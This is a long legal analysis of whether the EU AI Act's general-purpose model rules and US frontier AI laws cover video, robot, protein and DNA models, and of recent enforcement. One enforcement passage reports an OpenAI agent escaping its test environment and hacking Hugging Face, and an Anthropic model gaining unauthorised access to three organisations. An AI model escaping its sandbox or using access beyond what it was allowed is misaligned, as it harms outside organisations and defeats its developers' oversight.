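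Some voice assistants consist of three models: one transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes a reply, and another reads it aloud. Under the European Commission's examples, the transcription and speech models aren't general-purpose if they can do little else, so only the language model is likely to be. Other assistants use a single model that takes in speech and produces speech. Such a model generates language as audio, so it meets the Commission's criterion for general-purpose models if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP, even if it never produces text. If it can hold a conversation on almost any subject, it probably can't use the exception for narrow models.

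A company that builds an assistant on someone else's model is normally the provider of an AI system, while the model's supplier keeps the duties that apply to the model. The Act distinguishes models from systems because a model needs other components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

**Image-to-video models** turn a still picture into a video. If the user can also describe in words what should happen, the model probably meets the criterion, because it is close enough to a text-to-video model. If it accepts only a picture, the literal wording of paragraph 17 excludes it, but the example about image resolution suggests that the Commission might still count it as meeting the criterion. Even then, it would probably not count as general-purpose, because it performs just one operation on whatever picture it gets. A model that also generates spoken dialogue meets the criterion because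 it generates language, whatever inputs it accepts.

**Interactive world models.** An interactive world model, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, generates a scene frame by frame while a user moves around in it. The Commission lists playing video games and modelling physical systems as narrow activities, but a world model generates the game instead of playing it, and its output is video. If it can create many kinds of scene from a written description, it probably meets the criterion as a text-to-video model. A model that imitates a single game is probably too narrow. The hardest case is a model that starts from a photograph and responds only to button presses, because it has varied output but no text input.

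A robot model that outputs only movements, such as joint angles, doesn't meet the criterion, however much compute was used to train it. But it may be the best candidate for the opposite exception, a model that counts as general-purpose without meeting the criterion. A model that enables a robot to fold laundry, load a dishwasher and assemble furniture performs a range of distinct tasks, in the ordinary sense of those words. The developer's best counterargument would be that these are all ways of handling objects, and the definition doesn't specify how different two tasks must be to count as distinct.

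Many robot models can also write text, often because their developers started from a language model. If the released version can answer questions in words and was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations, it meets the criterion, even if customers use it only to move a robot arm. A developer who removed the ability to write text would have a better case that the model doesn't meet the criterion, though removing it might make the model worse at following instructions.

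Software agents also take actions, but they are easier to classify than robots. The European Commission treats an AI agent as typically containing a general-purpose model, and gives function calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software, as an example of an agent's actions. These commands are usually written as text or code, which counts as language under paragraph 17. A robot's movements usually don't count as language, but a developer could also write them as strings of digits, and it would be strange if that choice of format decided whether the law applied.

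Robots are subject to other EU rules however the model inside them is classified. According to Mayer Brown, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act called the Digital Omnibus moves the AI requirements for machinery into the EU's machinery law. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write the detailed rules for safety components.

### The ban on "nudification" apps

The Act's newest prohibition, by contrast, does not depend on training compute or generality. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The wording, reproduced in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), covers "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material".

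Mayer Brown divides the ban into three parts. Companies may not put a system on the EU market to create such material, or without reasonable measures to prevent it. People who deploy a system may not use it to create such material. The requirement for reasonable measures covers ordinary image generators whose developers never intended this use. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of suitable safeguards.

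The ban can therefore apply to models that the general-purpose rules leave out. For example, the Commission says a model that only fills in missing parts of images isn't general-purpose, even at 10^24 FLOP. An app that uses such a model to undress people in photographs is illegal whatever the model's size. The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is more than twice the maximum for breaking the general-purpose rules.

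But the ban covers systems, not models. I infer from the Act's distinction between the two that someone who uploads only a model's parameters, without an interface, may be able to argue that there is no system yet. The Commission may address this in its guidelines on the ban. The draft guidelines are open for consultation until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

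This kind of rule is also harder to enforce than one about very large models, because small developers can build the apps and publish them from anywhere. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ban had taken effect only a day earlier, so it is too soon to judge the law by this result. The Commission is also trying to reach the apps through large platforms. It demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta on how they stop such apps from spreading, according to Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026).

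Another rule that depends on output requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the results as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. Jarovsky notes that the grace period for systems on the market before August 2026 ended on 2 December. A company that sells a text-to-speech system may have no duties under the general-purpose rules but still have to mark every recording.

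### Revisions and enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission does not appear to have revised its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). In May 2026 their download page still gave a publication date of 18 July 2025, and at the end of July 2026 Mayer Brown described the same 10^23 threshold. Mayer Brown dated the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but neither date matches the Commission's page.

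The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Until then its AI Office, which supervises these models, had relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia.

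Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* draws on experience representing such providers. It reports that the AI Office expected them to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. The office asked providers in the systemic risk tier additional questions about their extra duties. So the office is using the two tiers in practice, but it starts from the providers' own classifications. The requests don't settle any of the difficult cases involving video or robots.

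A company that classified its model as narrow can't assume that regulators agree just because they haven't objected. The lower tier has no notification procedure, and the guidelines provide no way to get an exception confirmed in advance. It would be sensible for the company to record which tasks the model performs competently and how it tested this, and to do so again when the model gains new abilities.

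A model's release date can matter as much as its category. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Because the European Commission counts a provider's later versions as the same model, a product launched in late 2026 under a new name can still qualify for the 2027 deadline. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a product qualifies, because that can depend on unpublished training details.

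The most public dispute about scope so far has concerned agents that attacked outside organisations. In separate incidents, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), an account of Euronews's reporting, reports that the AI Office sent both companies requests for information and that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. One possible reason for doubt is that Article 3(63) excludes models that developers are still testing before release. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that a model may fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it publicly. The Commission's position on internal use supports this, at least where a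 company needs the model to provide a service to others.

In November the Commission requested more details from both companies, including how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. The same concern applies to the thresholds, because a provider that underestimates its compute may never notify the Commission.

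## Whether a protein or DNA model "generates language" under EU law

A protein or DNA model probably doesn't "generate language" in the sense the European Commission intends. It could still count as a general-purpose AI model, but someone would have to show that it is unusually general. Neither the Commission nor the Court of Justice seems to have ruled on such a model yet.

The largest version of ESM3 and the 40B version of Evo 2 exceed the 10^23 FLOP compute threshold in the Commission's indicative criterion, so whether they meet the criterion depends on what "language" means. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, argues that protein and DNA sequences count as language. Qureshi and colleagues set out the case that the sequences don't count, although, like Hopkins, they want the Act to cover ESM3.

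### The "language of life" argument

Hopkins, who advises on health security policy at Johns Hopkins University, points out that the Commission's guidelines refer to models that can "generate language" without specifying human language. The guidelines mention "natural language" only in a non-exhaustive list of examples. Hopkins argues that ESM3 reads and writes sequences in which different combinations of amino acids carry different meanings, much as words do, and makes the same point about the DNA sequences that Evo 2 handles.

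Some of the Commission's own scientists apply the word "language" to DNA and proteins. Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biology*, surveyed 480 biological AI models for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They define language inputs as ordered strings of symbols from a finite alphabet, such as DNA, RNA and protein sequences. Of the 130 models they sorted by type of input, 85 were language models. The Joint Research Centre's announcement of the study, *Biological AI models* (2026), has "the languages of life" in its subtitle.

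This usage is well established among scientists, but it would be far too broad as a legal test because it would exclude very little. Chess moves are also ordered strings of symbols from a finite alphabet, yet the Commission gives a chess model as an example that fails the criterion. Ruiz Serra and colleagues even describe cells and tissues as having a vocabulary and a grammar. Their study carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

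A better argument for Hopkins's reading is that the Commission counts computer code as text, so "language" can't mean only the languages people speak. A protein-coding sequence is a bit like a program because a cell can carry it out. But people write and read code, and a model that writes code can use it for a wide variety of tasks. The Commission also mentioned code in a footnote and could have done the same for biological sequences.

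### Communicating, storing knowledge and reasoning

The Commission chose language because models can use it to "communicate, store knowledge, and reason". Qureshi and colleagues argue that this can only describe human language. Hopkins answers that ESM3 does all three within biology.

Hopkins is convincing that ESM3 has knowledge, since it couldn't predict a protein's structure without having learned a lot about proteins. The model also combines constraints on sequence, structure and function, but whether that counts as reasoning depends on how loosely one uses the word. Hopkins is least convincing about communication, because a user can give ESM3 a partly specified protein and get back a completed one, but can't ask it to explain the sequence or how to use the protein in a laboratory.

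The Commission also treats language as the most versatile kind of output. If proteins counted as language, a model that generates only proteins would typically count as more versatile than one that can generate images of anything, which the Commission is unlikely to have meant.

ESM3 might also generate a little ordinary language, because it can predict a protein's function as readable keywords. The Commission counts even speech too poor to sustain a brief conversation as language. But ESM3 picks its keywords from a fixed set, so they work like labels, and if labels counted, a model that sorts photographs into "cat" and "dog" would generate language too.

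Even Hopkins's reading would leave out many biological models, because the criterion depends on what a model produces. AlphaFold, the best-known protein model, predicts three-dimensional structures and doesn't generate sequences. Both Hopkins and Qureshi et al. list it among the models that concern them.

### Whether generality within biology is enough

The meaning of "language" doesn't settle whether a model counts as general-purpose, because paragraph 20 of the guidelines allows exceptions in both directions. If proteins are a language, the provider of ESM3 has to argue that its largest version is too narrow to count, and if they aren't, the Commission has to show that this version is exceptionally general. The open version of ESM3 was trained with too little compute to meet the usual criterion, so it could count only if it were shown to be exceptionally general, whatever "language" means.

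Recital 98 gives the most direct support for including these models. It treats a model as general enough if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a lot of unlabelled data, and it sets no condition about language or compute. All six versions of ESM3 and Evo 2 compared earlier have more than a billion parameters. Qureshi and colleagues accept that the recital could allow ESM3 to be included.

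But a recital can't change the definition in the Act, and this one's criteria would also cover models that the Commission excludes. A weather model can have a billion parameters and learn from unlabelled data, but the Commission puts it outside the rules if it can do little besides forecast the weather.

Qureshi and colleagues read recital 99 as a hint that ESM3 is not a general-purpose AI model, because the recital's examples of flexible output are text, audio, images and video. They infer that legislators were thinking of the very broad capabilities that come from including human language. The inference is weak, since images and video aren't human language and the words "such as" show that the list isn't exhaustive.

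They also point out that ESM3 closely resembles one of the Commission's examples of an excluded model, which models physical systems. Proteins are physical systems, and protein folding is a physical problem. However, the Commission excludes that model only if it can competently perform no more than a narrow set of tasks, and people disagree about whether ESM3's tasks are narrow.

The Commission excludes the music model in its example because the model is narrow, so the example doesn't show that a broader model needs human language. They are therefore also wrong to infer from it that if a model that sings lyrics doesn't qualify, a model with no human language plainly can't.

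That leaves the question of whether ESM3 performs "a wide range of distinct tasks". Qureshi and colleagues list five:

- generating new protein sequences
- predicting a protein's structure
- finding a sequence that would fold into a given structure
- identifying what a protein does
- designing a protein in repeated steps

A biologist sees these as different jobs, but a lawyer could see them as the single job of translating between three descriptions of the same object. Evo 2 has a somewhat better case for doing different jobs, since it makes predictions about DNA, RNA and proteins from all domains of life and generates new DNA.

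The answer may depend on whether one counts a model's tasks or the uses of its output. The Commission includes image generators because their varied output suits many distinct tasks, and Hopkins applies the same reasoning to biology. Designed proteins can become medicines, industrial enzymes or laboratory markers, which are at least as different as an advertisement and a diagram. But the Commission didn't extend this reasoning to music generators, so a provider could reply that protein models are more like those than like image generators.

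Hopkins makes a less convincing argument about combining models. One biological model's output can be another's input, and together they may do far more than either could alone. This is true, but the Act's definition concerns what a single model can do. A weather model, for example, doesn't become general because a flood model uses its forecasts.

A provider could also quote Ruiz Serra and colleagues against the Commission. They describe biological tasks as typically narrow and domain-specific, and treat "generalist" biological AI, which would work across DNA, proteins and cells, as a future goal. But they are describing the whole field, and they single out Evo 2 as one of the few models that combine prediction and generation.

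The Commission could defend treating the largest versions of ESM3 and Evo 2 as general-purpose, but their providers would probably have a slightly stronger case that they are not. The Act does not settle whether generality within one science is enough, and the Commission's guidelines reserve paragraph 20 for exceptional cases.

### The order of classification

Even clear evidence that ESM3 could help someone cause a biological disaster wouldn't by itself put it in the systemic risk tier. The Act requires three questions, in this order:

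1. Does the Act apply to the model, or is the model exempt, for example because it is purely for research?
2. Is the model general-purpose under Article 3(63)?
3. Does it have high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, or has the Commission designated it under Article 51(1)(b)?

The third question applies only to models that pass the second. The Digital Omnibus doesn't seem to have changed this. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, is still headed "Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

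Annex XIII contains the criteria for designation, so it belongs to the third question. One criterion is a model's input and output modalities, including "the specific type of inputs and outputs (e.g. biological sequences)". Qureshi and colleagues take this as a sign that legislators had biological risks in mind, which is probably right. The example also gives some support to the idea that a biological model can be general-purpose. But it would make as much sense for a chatbot whose developer had added DNA or protein data to its training, so it doesn't show that a model trained only on sequences can pass the second question.

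Recital 110 is weaker evidence. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as systemic risks, and mentions that barriers to entry could fall, "including for weapons development". Qureshi and colleagues infer that legislators were thinking beyond models of human language. Yet people usually associate lower barriers with chatbots, which can explain things to novices. Sandbrink worried mainly that biological design tools could increase the maximum harm. Hopkins notes that the Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily use to show compliance, recognises both dangers, but the code applies only to general-purpose models.

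Annex XIII would become useful if a biological model passed the second question. The largest version of ESM3 used about a ninth of the compute at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities, and Evo 2 40B used less than a quarter, so both would enter the tier only if the Commission designated them. The annex refers to state-of-the-art thresholds "for each modality", which suggests that the Commission could compare a protein model with other protein models instead of with the best chatbots.

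Other criteria would make designation harder. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access, and ESM3 would probably score low on all three. ESM3 also dates from 2024, and the Commission expects the standard for the "most advanced models" to rise over time. In May, Biohub (2026) released ESMC, a newer ESM protein model, which it calls a "state-of-the-art language model".

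### Routes open under the present Act

The Commission could take most of the available routes without new legislation:

| Route | Who could take it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the guidelines to count biological sequences as language | European Commission | Models that generate sequences and exceed 10^23 FLOP would normally be general-purpose |
| Revise the guidelines to accept generality within one science | European Commission | Broad biological models could qualify, perhaps including small ones |
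| Treat a particular model as general-purpose | European Commission, or the provider voluntarily | The provider would have the lower tier's duties |
| Designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk | European Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel | The provider would have to evaluate the model and reduce its risks |
| Interpret the definition in a court case | Court of Justice | The interpretation would be authoritative |

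Hopkins prefers new guidance to decisions about individual models. Case-by-case decisions could treat similar models differently, and models that nobody brought to the AI Office's attention would stay unregulated. Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy, though they would also like the Commission to revise the guidelines.

Designation may be harder than they suggest. The Commission has a procedure for designating a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, but its guidelines describe no equivalent procedure for declaring a model general-purpose. The Commission would have to defend a broad reading of Article 3(63) when its own guidelines support a narrower one. An alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts, wouldn't avoid the problem, because these alerts also concern general-purpose models. Letting the Commission designate other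 models would require amending the Act.

New guidance alone wouldn't make anyone test ESM3 or Evo 2 for dangerous capabilities, because both would be in the lower tier unless the Commission designated them. For the Act to reduce biological risk from these models, the Commission would therefore have to accept them as general-purpose and then designate them.

The duties might also take effect late. A designated provider normally has to comply as soon as the Commission informs it of the decision. But ESM3 and Evo 2 came out before August 2025, so their providers would apparently have until 2 August 2027. By then, many people could have copies of the open versions. Legislators acknowledged in recital 112, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, that compliance measures may be harder to implement after an open-source release.

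### The research exemption

Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Hopkins thinks the exemption doesn't cover the largest version of ESM3, because that model isn't solely for research. Ruiz Serra and colleagues describe a much broader exemption that leaves models used for scientific research and development largely outside the Act's practical reach, even where biological models are otherwise within its scope.

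Hopkins's reading fits the text better. The exemption depends on the developer's purpose in building and supplying the model, so a model doesn't become exempt just because scientists use it. The licence on the model card for the open version of ESM3 allows commercial use, which makes it hard to claim that research is the only purpose. A research-only licence would make that claim easier, but the model would lose the open-source exemptions.

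Evo 2 has a better claim, because Arc Institute is a non-profit research group, and the Commission set aside research-only models from such groups when it chose its compute threshold. But NVIDIA, which sells chips for this kind of work, helped develop Evo 2, and companies can download the model as easily as universities can. The Commission would also have to decide whether Arc released Evo 2 in the course of a commercial activity. If it did not, Arc may never have placed the model on the EU market in the legal sense.

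### What the Joint Research Centre's study adds

Most biological models would not meet the criterion even if biological sequences counted as language, because they were trained with too little compute. Ruiz Serra and colleagues took 383 models from an Epoch AI dataset and another 97 from the scientific literature, and had training compute figures for 150 of them. The median was 2.65 × 10^20 FLOP, and three quarters of the 150 used about 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP or less, which is under a tenth of the Commission's threshold. Deciding that biological sequences are language would therefore directly affect only a small group of large models, unless many of the models with unknown compute are also large.

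That group could grow. The study found that the training compute of the largest biological models had increased 9.4-fold per year, and some could soon approach or exceed 10^25 FLOP, according to the study. At that rate, the record would have passed 10^25 about eight months after Evo 2's release in February 2025. But Evo 2 still had the highest figure in the study's data, collected in January 2026, so growth may have slowed. Passing 10^25 would have no legal effect on a model that isn't general-purpose.

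Ruiz Serra and colleagues write that risk assessments by developers of biological tools are currently outside the Act's scope. They cite another organisation's 2025 paper for this claim, so their statement adds little to the legal argument. They also write that the Act doesn't fully capture risks specific to biology.

Ruiz Serra and colleagues also find that the Act relies on evaluation methods that don't yet exist for biological foundation models. To designate ESM3 or Evo 2, the Commission would have to conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Without accepted tests, the Commission would struggle to justify that conclusion, and the provider would struggle to disprove it. Outside researchers can't easily supply the tests either, because the Epoch AI dataset has no information on whether parameters or training code are available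 for almost half of its 383 models. Ruiz Serra and colleagues suggest that the Commission consider setting up an independent scientific group to advise it on biosecurity risks and suitable assessment tools.

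## Testing whether US frontier model laws apply

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, and members of Congress have proposed several more. An earlier federal reporting rule, which lasted from October 2023 to January 2025, set a special threshold for biological models. It covered models that the later laws probably leave out.

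### The two thresholds in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report regularly to the federal government on their plans, their cybersecurity and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous capabilities. The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to define which models counted. Until then, according to the passage Epoch AI quotes, the order's two thresholds were 10^26 operations for "any model" and 10^23 for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data".

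This interim test depended on how much compute and what kind of data the developer used, not on whether the model was general. But the order also set a minimum size for dual-use foundation models, so it would have been hard to tell whether a small model above the lower compute threshold was covered.

The lower threshold was a thousandth of the general one, most likely because a biological model needs far less compute to be among the best in its field. The largest one in Epoch AI's data at the time, the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, used about 6 × 10^23 operations. That is roughly as many as GPT-3, a language model released three years earlier, and companies such as Meta and Google DeepMind regularly used ten or a hundred times more compute for other purposes. The general threshold of 10^26 was more than 160 times the compute used for xTrimoPGLM, but lowering it to 10^23 for all models would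 have covered many language models that were already out of date.

Few models crossed the lower threshold while it existed. The clearest American case is the largest version of ESM3, from 2024. xTrimoPGLM also crossed it, but its developers were in China, so a US reporting rule probably didn't apply to them. Over a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Evo 2 40B's training compute was more than twenty times the threshold, but Arc Institute released the model in February 2025, a month after the Trump administration revoked the order. Much of its training presumably took place while the order applied.

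### How a mixed model could avoid both thresholds

Epoch AI saw a potential gap in the order for models like Galactica-120B, whose data was only partly biological. To see how large the gap was, take a hypothetical model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, 40% of them on biological sequences. It used half as much compute as the general threshold. The lower threshold doesn't apply either, if "primarily" means more than half. But the compute used on biological data alone is

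0.4 × 5 × 10^25 = 2 × 10^25 operations

That is 200 times the lower threshold and about nine times as much as Evo 2 40B used in total.

There is enough biological data to build such a model. By a common rule of thumb, the amount of training data grows with the square root of compute, so Epoch AI's figure of ten trillion tokens for 10^25 operations becomes about 22 trillion for 5 × 10^25. Forty percent of that is about nine trillion, close to the 9.3 trillion that Evo 2 40B processed. The model could train on about as much DNA as Evo 2 did while still training mostly on text.

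Epoch AI suggests that mixed models may match or exceed smaller, purely biological ones. This is plausible but not certain, because a mixed model has to use the same parameters for everything else it learns. Training on text could make the model more useful to a non-expert, though, because the model could discuss a sequence as well as generate one.

A company was probably more likely to end up in the gap by accident, while building a general model for scientists, than by deliberate evasion. The developer of a purely biological model could have escaped the lower threshold by adding slightly more text than biological data, but this would have more than doubled the training compute just to avoid filing a report. Changing either number would not have closed the gap, because it came from the word "primarily". A threshold for the compute used on biological data, regardless of what else the model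 was trained on, would have covered the hypothetical model.

### The four conditions in California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. The statute, which the legal research site CounselStack reproduces, starts with a very broad definition of an AI model that would cover every model discussed so far. To be a frontier model, an AI model must also meet four conditions:

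1. Its developer trained it on "a broad data set".
2. Its developer designed it for "generality of output".
3. People can adapt it to "a wide range of distinctive tasks".
4. Its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

The first three conditions define a foundation model. A model that fails any one of them is outside the law, however much compute its developer used. SB 53's definitions don't explain what these three conditions mean.

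"Broad" could refer to the amount of data, the range of subjects or the number of different kinds of data. A chatbot's training data is broad in the first two ways and often in the third. Evo 2's training data is enormous and comes from all domains of life, but it is all DNA. The Stanford survey that introduced the term "foundation model" included protein sequences among its examples. This gives some support for counting biological data as broad, though the survey doesn't bind a California court.

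The second condition is the hardest for a specialised model to meet. The word "designed" suggests that the developer's aims matter, while the EU's definition concerns what a model can do. Design documents and marketing could therefore be evidence of those aims. A company that advertises a "general-purpose model for biology" would find it harder to argue that it designed the model to be narrow.

It is less clear what makes output general. Producing only one kind of output can't be enough to fail the test, because a chatbot may produce only text. Text counts as general because it can express almost anything. A DNA model produces only biological sequences, and a court might reasonably expect "generality" to extend beyond one science. Someone could still argue that DNA is general too, because it can encode a huge variety of proteins.

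The third condition is easier to meet than its EU counterpart because California requires only that people can adapt a model to a wide range of tasks, while the EU requires the model to be able to perform them competently. Epoch AI lists several tasks for which biologists fine-tune large protein models, including predicting the effects of mutations and a protein's structure, location in the cell and interactions with other proteins. ESM3 and Evo 2 would probably meet this condition, unless a court decided that all of these were variations on one task.

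Compute is simpler to assess. The total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) and other material modifications. The definition doesn't mention compute used to generate synthetic data, which the European Commission counts towards the EU's systemic risk threshold. The same model could therefore have a lower total under California law than under EU law.

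### Applying SB 53 to a chatbot, a video model and a DNA model

Here is how the four conditions might apply to three hypothetical models trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and to Evo 2 40B:

| Model | Broad data? | Designed for general output? | Adaptable? | Above 10^26? | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Video model, 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes | Probably |
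| DNA model, 2 × 10^26 | Arguable | Doubtful | Probably | Yes | Probably not |
| Evo 2 40B, 2.25 × 10^24 | Arguable | Doubtful | Probably | No | No |

The video model in the table learned from footage of many subjects and can generate almost any scene from a description. Its output is always video, but that video can be an advertisement, a cartoon or a simulated street for testing a self-driving car. If the developer had trained it only on medical scans, it would probably fail the first two conditions. SB 53 doesn't single out any kind of output, so the argument about whether a model "generates language" doesn't arise under the California law.

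For the largest known biological models, compute settles the question. Evo 2 40B would need about 44 times more training compute to reach 10^26, and the largest version of ESM3 is even further away. If Arc Institute scaled up Evo 2's parameters and training tokens equally, it would need about 270 billion parameters and 62 trillion tokens:

6 × 2.7 × 10^11 × 6.2 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 operations

That would be about seven passes over Evo 2's existing data set. It is a lot of computing for a biological model, but chatbot developers already operate at this scale. Growth in the record training compute for biological models seems to have slowed since Evo 2's release. At its earlier rate, the record would have reached 10^26 operations in late 2026.

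If someone trained such a DNA model, California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, would have to show that it was a foundation model. The best argument would be that it was trained on DNA from across the tree of life, that its output can be used in medicine, farming and industry, and that biologists can adapt it to dozens of tasks. The developer could answer that it designed the model only to generate and analyse DNA. I think the developer would have the stronger argument, mainly because of the second condition, but the Attorney General would have a reasonable case.

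The compute threshold measures how much arithmetic went into a model, and the foundation model definition concerns how wide a range of uses the model has, so neither measures danger directly. A specialised model can take a lot of arithmetic to train and still have a narrow range of uses.

This is a bit odd, because biological weapons are one of the dangers the law is meant to address. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

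- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists the scale of harm and these three kinds of conduct as four alternatives, but the statute requires both the harm and one of the three.

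The phrase "expert-level assistance" fits a chatbot that takes the place of a knowledgeable adviser better than it fits a design tool, where the worry is that the tool could extend what experts themselves can do. The law also excludes some harm that a model causes in combination with other software, which matters more for models that operate scientific tools.

### Which developers have duties in California

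A frontier developer is someone who has trained a frontier model, or started to train one, and has used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations to do so. Duties can therefore begin before training reaches that threshold.

This wording probably protects companies that adapt other people's models. Suppose a biotechnology company downloads a text model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it on DNA with another 10^24. The result is probably a frontier model if it remains general, because the original training counts toward the threshold. But the company used only a hundredth of the threshold, so it probably isn't a frontier developer. It also wouldn't become a model provider in the EU under the European Commission's one-third rule.

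SB 53 has a second tier for "large frontier developers", whose gross revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include parent companies, so a small AI laboratory inside a large corporation can be in this tier. Legislators originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million.

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
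|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report before deploying a frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks | No | Yes |

The transparency report covers the model's intended uses, the kinds of data it handles and any restrictions on its use. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

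The framework is the part most likely to lead to serious testing, because in it the company must explain how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. A non-profit institute with a DNA model above 10^26 operations might not have to write one, even if the model met all four conditions, because its revenue would probably be too low. A smaller developer can't avoid the lower tier by releasing its model as open source, because "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, and the definitions contain no exemption for open-source releases.

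California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", but the legislature has to adopt them, so the definitions can't change quickly. An earlier draft of the law would have let the Attorney General change definitions by regulation.

### New York and Illinois

By October 2026, all three states had enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

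New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is easy to get wrong because it changed after the legislature passed it. The version passed in 2025 applied its threshold of 10^26 operations to any "artificial intelligence model", not only foundation models. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that this version covered developers who had spent at least $100 million on compute, with no revenue test. A very large DNA model could therefore have qualified whether or not its output counted as general.

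Governor Kathy Hochul then agreed with legislators on amendments that brought the act closer to California's law. Many published comparisons, including the Future of Privacy Forum's, describe the earlier version. The developer of a specialised model should check whether the amended act defines "frontier model" in terms of "foundation model". If it does, the arguments about SB 53 apply in New York too.

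Illinois's SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature when Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with a federal proposal. Unlike the three state laws, the federal proposal set a revenue threshold for ordinary "frontier developers". This suggests that a company with little revenue could still be a frontier developer in Illinois, as it can in California. The state laws' definitions may differ, even though a July 2026 congressional summary calls the laws "closely related", and a single different word could matter for a DNA model.

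CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the California and New York laws both put obligations only on model developers. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed, would also have put duties on companies that supply computing power and on auditors.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The bill grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That draft also defined foundation and frontier models (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*).

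The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats California's three conditions for a foundation model word for word, including the phrase "distinctive tasks". It adds only one condition, that the model must be available or used in interstate or foreign commerce. The compute threshold is also the same, so a DNA model that does not meet California's definition would not meet this one either.

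The bill differs more in how it sorts developers:

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
| Very large developer | No such tier | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
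| Weapon-related risk | "Expert-level assistance" | Assistance that isn't publicly available |
| Changes to the thresholds | By the legislature | By a Commerce Department official, but only upwards |

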